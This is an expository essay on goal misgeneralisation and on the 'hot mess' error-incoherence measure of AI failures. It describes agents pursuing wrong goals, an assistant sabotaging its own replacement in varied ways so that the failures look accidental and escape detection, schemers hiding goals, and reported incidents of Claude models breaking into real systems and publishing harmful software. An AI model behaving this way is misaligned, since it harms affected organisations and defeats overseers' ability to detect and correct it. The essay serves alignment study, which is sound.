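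A reviewer of the post found several of the definitions confusing. Nothing can perform well in every situation, so "performs well" needs a limit on which situations count, and the post doesn't give one. The reviewer also described a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds an unaligned AI. By the first implication, this researcher must lack capability robustness, but the reviewer couldn't see in what sense. Another commenter pointed out that a weak robot built to beat you at chess would play good moves, while a stronger one might drug your tea. Hubinger then redefined intent alignment in terms of optimal behaviour, which makes the weak robot unaligned too.

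### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places.

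The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, "get the coin" and "move right" had earned the same reward, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to make agents collect it anywhere.

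Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often an agent with the original training collects a displaced coin in *CoinRun*. The agent collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. However, the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect it without seeking it. A program that had learned nothing and chose at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at surviving. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it.

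Other evidence mostly supports this. Shah and colleagues' agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin a little less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

Another possibility is that the agents had learned to head for the wall beside the coin, rather than simply to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The system had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the part that chooses actions and reaching the wall in the part that estimates reward.

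Similar behaviour appeared in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. In another game, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

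Very little extra information can correct the goal. Armstrong and colleagues, who work partly at the company Aligned AI, used its proprietary algorithm to examine 50 of the new levels without any reward signal. The algorithm produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, and a person could choose between them by looking at a picture of each. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent collected 71.70% of displaced coins. An agent that pursued both hypotheses, with no help from a person, collected 65.42%. The better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's subtitle overstates the result by describing the problem as solved.

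*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports some success with a method that automatically favours training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that runs past coins does badly on levels with displaced coins, so the method gives it more of those levels. The method still needs a level generator that can displace the coin, so someone must have allowed for that possibility.

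### Why a correct specification is not enough

In CoinRun, the reward was right in every training level. Shah and colleagues explain why this doesn't settle what a system learns. Let s(f, D) be the score of a system f on a set of situations D. Training can only compare scores on the training data, and two systems may do equally well there:

s(f₁, D_train) ≈ s(f₂, D_train), but s(f₁, D_use) > s(f₂, D_use)

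Whether training produces f₁ or f₂ depends on chance and on which is easier for the network to learn, as with the classifier that recognised grass instead of cows.

This is a different problem from a badly written reward. Anna's mail assistant, trained to leave as few old messages as possible, would earn a high training score for deleting her contract, because the reward was wrong. The CoinRun agent scores low on its own reward once the coin has moved. Its reward was correct, but in the training levels, pursuing an easier goal earned the same reward as pursuing the intended one.

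Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values and then answering. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied, even though the prompt included an instruction to provide the value once all the variables were known. Gopher could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as though it had to ask at least one question first. The researchers had not adjusted its weights for this task, so the prompt alone was enough to leave the goal ambiguous, although all ten examples were correct.

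InstructGPT is a less certain example. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned from innocent questions that it should always be informative. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the specification was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

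### Newer language models and agents

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, August 2026) reports a close counterpart to CoinRun. Mishra and colleagues trained small and medium-sized language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in a random position.

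Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, compared with about 67% for a copy trained on shuffled answers. Guessing would score 25%. The two largest Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, mostly didn't learn the shortcut, but size can't be the whole explanation because the Llama model has 8 billion weights and did learn it.

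Some of the models still worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway, so they hadn't simply forgotten their mathematics. In 66% of cases, another language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the right answer but its choice was wrong. The rate was 19% under a stricter check for the correct final number in the reasoning. Both rates were far higher than after training on shuffled answers (6% and 0%).

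The habit of choosing option A also spread to other subjects. When a single prompt offered Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful act and honest work, it chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. A tester who tried only the first arrangement might have concluded that mathematics training had made the model malicious. Further training on shuffled answers helped some models more than others. In two of its three training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of unrelated general-knowledge questions.

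Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a more extreme separation of skill from behaviour in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answers science questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", and Bob does the opposite. At first, the model played each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

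Training had made the model play Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses questions labelled B. Barzdukas and colleagues say this is "not well modeled as a capabilities failure", which seems right, because the model could answer the same question under the other label. But they had built the refusals in, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that ordinary training produces it. In another version, questions were labelled by year, and a model trained on 2025 questions underperformed on 2026 and 2027 questions. If a real model behaved this way, it would keep underperforming on each new year's work even if it were regularly retrained on recent work.

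An agent can also lose its goal during a job, without any further training. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested recent models in a simulated stock-trading task. The models largely kept to their original objective when they did all the work themselves. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already strayed from the objective, they often strayed too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted this consistently.

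### An ordinary error or a special danger

There is a good case that goal misgeneralisation is ordinary generalisation error under another name. Shah and colleagues call it a strict subset of generalisation failures. One of their examples is an image classifier that another group trained to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which all the wolves were in snow. The classifier learned to look for the snow, which Shah and colleagues say can be interpreted as a misgeneralised goal of detecting snow. If that counts as a goal, so does any shortcut a classifier learns, and it is unclear what the word "goal" adds.

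The two kinds of failure also share remedies. More varied training helps with both. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose their own targets and plan how to reach them. Teaching these agents to recognise unreachable targets reduced both kinds of failure, because judging whether a target is reachable takes skill and also helps an agent reject bad targets. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats all of alignment as a generalisation problem. It proposes training on several imperfect measures of what people want and testing on other measures kept out of training, much as researchers already hold back examples for testing.

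Rohin Shah raised a related doubt in a 2020 response to Hubinger's post. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more data, computing power and model capacity, with no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness, and he preferred not to separate them so sharply. Two years later, he was a lead author of the paper that separates them. The positions are compatible because a distinction can be useful without being sharp, but his doubt still applies to intermediate cases.

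The main argument for a separate category is that a system that fails while keeping its skills can do more damage. The agent with the inverted view stood still and scored about zero, while the one following the wrong bot scored well below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one only risks accidents. Accidents can also be severe, as the 737 MAX crashes were, but a competent system might work around attempts to stop it, which an incompetent one won't do.

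*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. A better model of the world normally helps the agent behave more sensibly in new situations, but if its model of reward is systematically wrong, better predictions help it pursue the wrong thing. On this argument, an improvement that fixes the failure in the lower-left cell of the table can worsen the one in the upper-right cell.

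Shah and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented programming assistant. Programmers compare pairs of its code changes, and its developers use these judgements to reward it for better changes. The assistant instead learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, which people press to accept a change into a project. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Once it becomes capable enough, it hacks into financial systems and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible in its details but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. They acknowledge that they designed many of their real examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

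Goal misgeneralisation can be both a robustness failure and an alignment failure. It arises as a robustness failure, because training left two possible goals open and a new situation revealed which one the system had learned. The resulting system is also misaligned, at least under Carlsmith's definition, because its unintended behaviour comes from a problem with its objectives.

Christiano's definition gives a slightly different answer. On his preferred reading, the CoinRun agent was not aligned even when it was collecting every coin because, like the machine built to buy oranges, it had no notion of what its developers wanted. Moving the coin revealed this lack of alignment but didn't cause it.

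### Reading a goal into behaviour

All of this assumes we can say what a system's goal is. Shah and colleagues use a deliberately undemanding test, under which a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view the system as performing the corresponding task well. The system doesn't need an internal representation of the goal or any desire to achieve it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could also achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training or with a different prompt.

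The objection to this distinction is that observers choose which goal counts as the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of the runs they counted. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether they wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and its training was consistent with both.

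A commenter on *2-D Robustness* took the objection further, asking whether every loss of skill could be redescribed as a change of goal. Suppose a robot plans its route badly and drives into a corner. An observer who assumes that it plans perfectly will conclude that its goal was to reach the corner. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, because a bad plan for one goal can produce the same behaviour as a good plan for another. Another commenter, drawing on work by Armstrong and Mindermann, accepted that some extra assumption is always necessary but replied that we usually have extra information. If the robot reaches its destination when it has more time to search for a route, poor planning is the better explanation.

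Langosco and colleagues tried to make the judgement mathematical. They compare two explanations of a path τ through an environment. On one, the system is an agent pursuing some reward R. On the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d for responding to what it observes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the probability of each reward or rule before the path is observed. A system's goal has misgeneralised if the system earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

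On a small grid, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading directly to the goal's old location came from an agent. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the probability was about 0.07. But the researchers had generated these paths by rule to imitate the two failures, so they tested the formula only on clear cases. They concede that it quickly becomes impractical in complex environments and that it is hard to draw up a useful list of possible goals. The formula's result also depends on which rules count as simple. "Keep moving right and jump over things" could be a goal or a fixed rule. The random program that collected 55.50% of the displaced coins had no goal.

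A better reply to the objection is that an attributed goal can predict what a system does next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour the agents had never seen. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

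σ(score A − score B)

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving one half. They estimated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, whereas tossing a coin would be right about half the time. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target.

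An observer who was inventing preferences couldn't have predicted the held-out choices so well. The result doesn't show that the agents represent goals internally, since a network that responds strongly to crosses would also choose them consistently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid, and found that its internal calculations encoded the approximate locations of the model and its goal. The researchers describe this as consistent with goal-directedness, though irrelevant objects that looked like goals also influenced the model's route.

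### Two robots and a vase

Suppose a developer trains two cleaning robots and correctly scores each practice run by whether every object ends up undamaged and where its owner wants it. Both robots then enter a house whose owner wants the thin glass vase on the table to stay there. Neither robot has encountered a glass vase before.

The first robot loses its skill when it handles the vase, because it trained with wooden and metal ornaments. When it lifts the vase to dust underneath, it grips it as firmly as it would a brass candlestick and breaks it. The second robot trained in homes whose owners liked their tables bare, so clearing the table always earned full marks. It picks the vase up gently and puts it at the back of a cupboard. It handles the new object skilfully, but clearing the table is the wrong goal in this house.

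The second robot does less harm here, since the owner can recover the vase. The argument that its kind of failure is more dangerous is about what happens as the robots improve. Better grip control would fix the first robot but only help the second put away more fragile things.

Someone could still describe the robots the other way round. Perhaps the first has the goal of gripping everything with the same force and does so very well. That would explain the breakage, but then the robot should go on gripping glass just as hard after learning how easily it breaks. Perhaps the second is trying to put things where the owner wants them but has a false belief about vases, like the assistant who bought apples for someone who preferred oranges. The owner can test this by putting the vase back on the table and explaining that it belongs there. A robot with a false belief should leave it there from then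 on if it understands and remembers the explanation, whereas a robot whose goal is a bare table may put it in the cupboard again the next day.

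## Consistent errors and erratic errors

A robot that puts the same vase in the cupboard every day seems to want a bare table. If it put the vase away on Monday, left it alone on Tuesday and knocked it over on Wednesday, we would be more likely to think it was malfunctioning. Some researchers have turned this intuition into a statistic by running a system many times on the same task and measuring how much of its error repeats. They propose that repeated errors suggest a wrong aim, while errors that vary between runs suggest an accident. The method is appealing because it doesn't require inspecting the system's weights or guessing its goal.

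### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and a system answers it several times. The average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average of (answer − 10)² = (mean answer − 10)² + average of (answer − mean answer)²

A system's total error is the sum of its squared bias and its variance. The squared bias measures how far the system's typical answer is from the target, and the variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their mean. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 when the system makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its mistakes cancel out on average.

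| Four answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 14, 18 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 1/3 |
| 9, 11, 11, 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |

The systems in the first two rows are equally inaccurate, but averaging each system's answers would remove all of the second system's error and none of the first's. The system in the last row has less bias and less variance than the one above it, and its total error is 3 instead of 24. But its error incoherence is twice as high, because the difference in bias is proportionally larger than the difference in variance. So a rise in error incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that a system has become more erratic.

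### The "hot mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues applied this measure to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026, later at ICLR). They asked whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software. They also asked the models about their attitudes to matters such as being switched off. They ran each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variation in the answers came from changes in the input.

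Letters can't be averaged like numbers, so for multiple-choice questions they used probabilities. Write y for the distribution that puts all its probability on the right option, and f for the distribution a model gives in one run. Then f̄ is the average over all runs, which they calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaled to add up to 1. The error splits as

average of −log f(right option) = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

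where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that OpenAI's researchers used to keep GPT-2 close to normal English. The first term plays the part of the squared bias and the second is the variance. For a whole set of questions, the researchers added up the variances and divided by the sum of the errors.

Their most robust finding is that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This held in every model and task they measured. Models reason for longer about hard questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. This may be because small deviations accumulate over a long job unless something corrects them.

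*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that longer runs scatter more because of the questions, whichever model is answering. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, whereas a long argument can be found for almost any of them. The correlation isn't in dispute, so a user who has to rely on a long run should still expect less repeatable errors. But the objection weakens the case for treating the scatter as evidence of how models pursue goals.

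Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging answers reduced it much more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group. Averaging is hard to apply to an agent acting in the world, because once it has deleted an email, for example, it usually can't go back and try again.

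As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. Incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with model size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.

The paper also reports a small survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, its senior author, had published in 2023. Four people chose a total of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about how AI systems will fail. One commenter on the original blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, pointed out that institutions may become well known by being either intelligent or coherent. A list of well-known institutions could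 then show a negative correlation between the two qualities even if there isn't one in general. Other commenters suspected that people call simple things coherent because their behaviour is easy to describe.

In a more controlled, synthetic experiment, the researchers trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function had four variables and a single lowest point, like a bowl. Each model received its current position as a string of digits and wrote out the next step. It then ran for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. However, the models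 always wrote the most probable next digit, so chance played no part in a run. The variance came from the different starting points, so it is a different quantity from the scatter of 30 answers to one question.

The paper predicts from these results that AIs will "sometimes cause industrial accidents" but be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

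They still treat goals as important. They divide bias into two kinds, one in which the model departs from its training objective and one in which that objective departs from what the developers intended. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had the first problem, and Anna's assistant, trained to leave as few messages as possible, had the second. Greater capability might reduce the first kind but wouldn't correct a bad reward, so they recommend giving more attention to badly specified goals.

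### A ratio that rises with accuracy

In an appendix to *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran the paper's code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question.

| How the nine answers fell | Error incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, three on one wrong option and two on the other | 0.997 |
| Three on each option | 0.940 |
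| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score for incoherence, above a model that answers at random. This happens because, when each run produces a single letter, the average f̄ puts almost all its probability on the most common letter. If that letter is right, the bias disappears and all the remaining error counts as variance, however little of it there is. The measure is then roughly

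(share of answers that differ from the most common one) ÷ (share of answers that are wrong)

which gives (1/9) ÷ (8/9) = 0.125 in the last row.

Combining questions makes the effect stronger. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and is right 70% of the time on another. Its error incoherence over the two is 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.23. A larger model always gets the first question right and gets the second right 90% of the time, so its error incoherence is 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1. The larger model changes its answer less often, but its measured incoherence is more than four times as high.

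The SWE-bench measure is similar, but it uses squares instead of logarithms. The researchers recorded each software test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and compared the results with a perfect row of ones. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, its squared bias is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p) and its total error is 1 − p. For any single test that sometimes fails, error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which equals p, the pass rate.

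Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original multiple-choice data using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families. They found the same on GPQA. This is strong evidence against interpreting the results on scale to mean that larger models behave more erratically. The finding about length holds up better, because the longer and shorter runs had nearly the same accuracy.

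Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as a ratio so that they can compare models with different error rates, and they state that a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher incoherence. Readers can be misled if they take "more incoherent" in its everyday sense.

### What a wrong answer reveals about motives

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM (2026) made that complaint about the word and a more fundamental one about the inference. A system can be biased because it lacks an ability or because it has a propensity to do something else. The small models in the synthetic experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path to it, and nothing suggests that they had a different goal. Similarly, a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a misconception about chemistry. If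 a larger model gets the question right, bias has fallen, but we have learned nothing about either model's motives.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that a lack of ability can itself cause a propensity, and asked whether the critic meant "intention" instead. His reply is reasonable if alignment means doing what people want, as in the task-reliability sense, because a repeated mistake is then misalignment whatever caused it. But the objection succeeds on Christiano's definition, under which alignment depends only on intention.

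RobertM also described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is variance, so it is extremely "incoherent", but RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that it won't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model had not been trained to pursue would probably vary between runs and over time. That may be true of measured errors, but a system hiding a harmful goal could answer every science question correctly and pass every software test, so its results on those tasks would be little evidence of what it might do elsewhere.

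RobertM accused the paper of assuming away deceptive schemers, systems that behave well until they have a chance to pursue their own ends. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want, which counts as bias. This is correct in principle, but the bias would appear only if someone tested the schemer in a situation where it acted and measured the outcome it was after.

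One of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and revised it in response. The revised post uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

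He still defended the paper, arguing that incoherence rises with intelligence in two of the three settings in its main comparison. But those two are the survey and the synthetic optimiser, and the setting that tested language models gave the mixed result. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still included the forecast of industrial accidents.

Even if the forecast is right, erratic systems could do a great deal of harm. In the 2023 discussion, a commenter noted that people are far less coherent than amoebas by the survey's standards, but kill huge numbers of them with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing. On this view, limits on the stronger party's power protect the weaker one, and inconsistency alone may not limit that power enough.

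### Many causes of scatter

A single figure for incoherence also combines errors with very different causes, so it doesn't indicate which remedy to try. For example, an agent may delete a message in only some runs. If the surrounding program sometimes drops an instruction, a program that preserves instructions would fix the problem. If the model sometimes skips a check, training that rewards checking might fix it. If the model occasionally picks an unlikely word, comparing several runs would help.

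Variation is sometimes not the model's fault. Graham and colleagues identify two other sources, ambiguity and indifference. If Anna asks her assistant to "clear out" her old messages, it may archive them in one run and delete them in the next because the phrase can mean either. Indifference matters when a test forces a choice. Graham and colleagues cite a study that asked models which country's citizens they would save and found that the models chose a given country with some probability. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

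To exclude both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers. In one, someone who has drunk four beers wants to be told it is fine to drive home. They put each question to a model 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, the method used to produce emergent misalignment, averaged about 2.4. When the researchers asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. In other answers, it sometimes claimed to seek power and sometimes said it followed the rules.

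These fine-tuned models are standard laboratory examples of misalignment, yet their behaviour is erratic. Graham and colleagues lean towards the view that many of them are broken and make poor stand-ins for a system that coherently pursues a bad goal. One could also conclude that a model with a bad disposition may still act erratically. The insecure-code model had also become less competent, scoring 78% on a school mathematics test on which the original model scored 94%. But loss of skill can't be the whole explanation, because some of the other fine-tuned models kept their mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves more than the ordinary models did.

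### Testing the inference on Anna's assistant

Suppose Anna's developer makes 30 copies of her mailbox and runs the assistant on each. The buggy archive tool erases any attachment too large to copy, so the contract disappears all 30 times. The error incoherence is 0, which is supposed to suggest a wrong aim, even though the model asked for the right operation in every run. A false belief can have the same effect. If the model always concludes from the matching file names that the draft and the signed contract are duplicates, it will delete the contract every time while trying to do what Anna wants. The MCAS software similarly pushed the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of one bad sensor.

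*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a gradual version of this problem, which it calls "epistemic drift". A model's outputs slowly move away from the truth but remain consistent with one another, so the model continues to pass its checks. Kinne has founded a company with a method for detecting such drift and so has an interest in the diagnosis, but it could happen. For example, a model with out-of-date medical knowledge could give everyone the same obsolete advice without pursuing a bad goal. The bias–variance framework can detect this if someone compares the advice with an up-to-date answer key, because the drift then shows up as bias, though Kinne argues that the framework can't detect it. The framework still can't distinguish outdated knowledge from a wrong aim.

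The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a deliberate failure can look accidental. Suppose the assistant wants to stop Anna from replacing it, and she needs four things to make the switch: the contract, the new supplier's latest message, a meeting in her calendar and a payment reminder. In every run, the assistant removes one of the four at random. If the developer scores the four items separately, as in the SWE-bench measure, each survives 75% of the time, so the error incoherence is 0.75 and the failures look mostly accidental. If the developer records only whether the switch went ahead, the same behaviour counts as a failure in every run and the error incoherence is 0. Varying its methods would also be a sensible way for the assistant to avoid being caught.

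Rare sabotage looks even more like an accident. If an assistant deliberately deleted the contract in one run out of 30, its error incoherence on that item would be about 0.97, and the figure would get closer to 1 as the deletions became rarer.

The original intuition still has some value. A skilled system with a fixed goal will often have one best way of achieving it, so failures that all lead to the same unwanted outcome are better evidence of a wrong goal than failures with varied outcomes. But the inference depends on choosing the right outcome to measure, and it needs support from other evidence, such as signs that the system had the skill and information to do better.

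The measure is more useful for deciding whether repetition will help. If the contract disappears in 4 runs out of 30, the developer could have the assistant plan the job three times and delete only what all three plans agree on. If the plans are independent and go wrong at the same rate, the chance of losing the contract falls from about 13% to about 0.2%, whether the cause was carelessness or sabotage. If the contract disappears in all 30 runs, making more plans won't save it, and the developer has to find out why the assistant keeps deleting it.

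## Telling the two kinds of failure apart in a real case

To find out why the assistant keeps deleting the contract, its developer can check whether the assistant was able to do better and could tell what Anna wanted. The developer can also read the assistant's reasoning for signs of a mistake, or correct the false belief it seems to hold and see whether the deletions stop. Each of these tests can mislead. In July 2026, Anthropic relied mostly on Claude models' stated reasoning to explain why they had broken into real computer systems during security tests, but it changed its conclusion in September after trying other methods.

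### Ability and understanding

OpenAI researchers proposed a test of the first kind in 2021 for Codex, a language model that completes computer programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) call a model intent misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is both

- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

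A model counts as capable of giving the right answer if a better prompt or a little extra training would bring that answer out, even if the model doesn't normally give it.

Codex did badly by this standard. When the researchers put code with subtle bugs in the prompt, it wrote worse code than it did after clean examples, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size. Codex could write the better program, but it had learned to continue a text in the style in which it began.

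The definition is attractive because nobody has to work out what the model is aiming at, but it also counts some innocent failures as misalignment. If Anna's assistant handles the two contracts correctly in 29 runs out of 30, it clearly can do the task and can tell what she wants, so under this definition its one slip makes it intent misaligned. The model that mistook a winmail.dat file for spam would also be misaligned if a one-line hint would have been enough for it to recognise the format. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their definition has problems. It works best for ruling out the explanation that the system couldn't have done any better, but it doesn't rule out carelessness or distraction.

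### Stated reasoning and corrected beliefs

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If Anna's assistant had written "these two files are identical, so one can go", the developer would have good reason to suspect an honest mistake. But a model doesn't write down everything that influences it. It may also arrive at a belief because the belief justifies what it was going to do anyway, and such a rationalisation can look just like a mistake.

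A stronger test is to correct the belief and see what the system does, as the owner of the glass vase could with the cleaning robot. Researchers usually do this by resampling. They cut off the record of a run at some point, edit what the model has seen, and let the model continue from there many times.

Either result can be misleading. A model may stop because the correction sounds like an order, whatever it believed before, or because the edited record looks like a test of its conduct. A model that carries on may have missed the correction, as agents sometimes miss instructions in a long conversation.

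### Anthropic's first verdict

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations across six runs.

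The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and test set-up around the model). It had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had done the exercise they were given with a false but, in Anthropic's view, arguably reasonable belief about where they were. The newest of the three had also stopped when it realised its target was real. On this account, the models resemble Christiano's example of an assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges.

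Even in July, part of the record fitted this account badly. In the most troubling run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic thought that a human participant would have realised from the lengths Mythos 5 went to that this was no longer an exercise, and that the model's actions fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed.

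Anthropic revised its verdict in two steps. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. Anthropic's full assessment, published on 9 September, identified these issues as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

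### What the experiments on Mythos 5 found

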